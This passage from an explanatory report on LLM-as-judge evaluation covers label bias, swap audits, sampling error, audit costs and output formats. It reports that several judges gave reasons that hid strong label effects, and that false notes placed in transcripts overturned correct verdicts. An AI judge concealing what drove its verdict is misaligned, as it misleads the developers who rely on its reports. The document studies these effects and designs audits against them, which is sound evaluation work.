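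This is good evidence that a second look can correct verdicts, but we can learn little about disclosure from it, because Claude was shown the verdict without the reasoning behind it. When Yin and colleagues also told Claude that the verdict came from a different model, the results changed by at most 0.8 points. Claude was therefore probably assessing the verdict as an outsider would, without special access to how it had reached that verdict.

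With the popularity remark, the check changed Claude's accuracy only when it named the bias. Asking only about "any systematic bias" left accuracy at 95.4%, the same as with no check. There was little room for improvement, but developers shouldn't count on a general self-check to catch a cue they haven't thought of.

### Hiding labels and swapping them

The most reliable way to keep a label from biasing a judge is to remove it from the prompt, although the judge can still respond to a date if the answer itself reveals it. Hiding the labels would have removed nearly all of the bias that Chae and colleagues found. Even when they excluded two judges that discriminated poorly between items, the label had an effect of 0.47 points, while the real source had a non-significant effect of 0.08 points.

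Some labels have to stay in the judge's input. A judge of medical advice may need the year of the guidelines that apply, and an agent's transcript may contain a reviewer's opinion that can't be removed without damaging the rest. In those cases the developer needs to know how strongly the label affects the verdicts.

Comparing verdicts with hidden and visible labels can reveal a difference but not its cause. When Tapwal and colleagues showed labels on pairs of summaries by the same model, between 29% and 51% of direct verdicts moved towards the first summary, which always had the LLM label. Swapping the labels, as Marioriyad and colleagues did with dates, can separate a preference for the label from a preference for the position.

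A full audit therefore runs each item without labels, with labels, and with the labels swapped. Blandfort and colleagues used the equivalent design for moral choices and found asymmetries that a baseline alone would miss. On two of their three benchmarks, in about 40% of the conditions where a model seemed neutral without a cue, it was significantly easier to push one way than the other. Brown and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in judges. On four of five datasets, a false note that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a false note that it had succeeded. The note had about twice the effect in the system prompt or a final user message as in the middle of the transcript, so an audit should put the label where the real prompt has it.

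The audit also needs an exact repeat of one run to measure random changes. Blandfort and colleagues' baselines moved by 1.1 to 2.5 points when they reran them, whereas the cues caused average shifts of 12 to 18 points. Individual verdicts are less stable than such averages. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate over repeated comparisons ranged from 0% on some questions to 46% on another, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from a single swap on that last question.

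Swapping a label tests for bias only if the label should be irrelevant to the judgment. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) audited models on 3,000 decisions about people, changing details such as a name or the university that awarded a degree. A name should never matter to a hiring decision, but some employers would defend taking the university into account. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) faced a harder problem in legal reasoning, because replacing the cited authority also changed the legal question. Similarly, changing the date on an explanation of road salt is safe, but changing it on tax advice can affect whether the advice is correct.

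### What 1,000 items cost

Suppose each judgement takes 1,500 tokens of input and a JSON reply takes 50 tokens. A prose explanation, whether in a first reply or a self-check, takes 300. Assume prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. (These prices are only illustrative.)

| Procedure for 1,000 items | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON verdict and brief reason | 1.5 million | 0.05 million | $1.75 |
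| Two-pass generation, second call returns only a number | 1.9 million | 0.31 million | $3.45 |
| JSON with labels both ways round | 3.0 million | 0.10 million | $3.50 |
| JSON verdict, self-check and reconsideration | 5.0 million | 0.40 million | $7.00 |
| JSON, full audit of every item (four runs) | 6.0 million | 0.20 million | $7.00 |
| JSON, full audit of 200 items only | 2.4 million | 0.08 million | $2.80 |

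Yang and colleagues put the added cost of their detector at $2.38 per 1,000 items. The detector took 6.6 seconds per item, or almost two hours for 1,000 items processed one at a time.

Auditing a sample is much cheaper than auditing everything, but less precise. If $b$ verdicts follow the new label and $c$ follow the old one among $n$ pairs, the standard error of the net shift is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

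With 200 pairs, $b = 40$ and $c = 10$, the net shift is 15 points, with a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, the margin is about 3 points. The smaller audit is enough to show that the judge has a problem, and most developers could stop there and hide the label.

If the label has to stay, the developer can run every item in both orders and accept only the verdicts that agree. In this example, a quarter of the items get conflicting verdicts, so the developer has to record 250 of every 1,000 as ties or pass them to a person. Reviewing 250 items at two minutes each would take a person more than eight hours and cost far more than all the tokens in the table.

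### The formats compared

"Untested" in the table below marks cells for which no measurement on judges appears to exist.

| Format | Parsing | Cost | Accuracy | Room for disclosure | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-first JSON, brief reason | Easy | Lowest | Sometimes better than reasons-first, sometimes worse | Little | Poor: several judges hid strong label effects |
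| Reasons-first JSON | Easy | Rises with the length of the reasons | Mixed, as above | Depends on the length limit | Untested |
| Free prose | Hard | Moderate | No format cost, by definition | Ample | Examples of disclosure, but no rates |
| Two-pass, first reply kept | Easy | About double the tokens | Most of the loss recovered on reasoning tasks; untested on judges | Ample, in the first reply | Untested |
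| Trace, then JSON | Easy | Depends on the length of the trace | Higher for small Qwen3 judges | Ample, but closed models hide it | Examples, and one doubtful count of zero |
| Locked notes, then verdict | Easy | At least two calls | Agreement with people 4 to 6 points lower for two judges | Some, but for merits more than labels | Untested |
| JSON with a field for influences | Easy | Low | Untested on judges; lower in one test with misleading hints | A dedicated field | Untested on judges |

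A swap audit works with every format in the table because it needs only the verdicts. Filling in the last column also requires reading the reasons given for the verdicts that changed.
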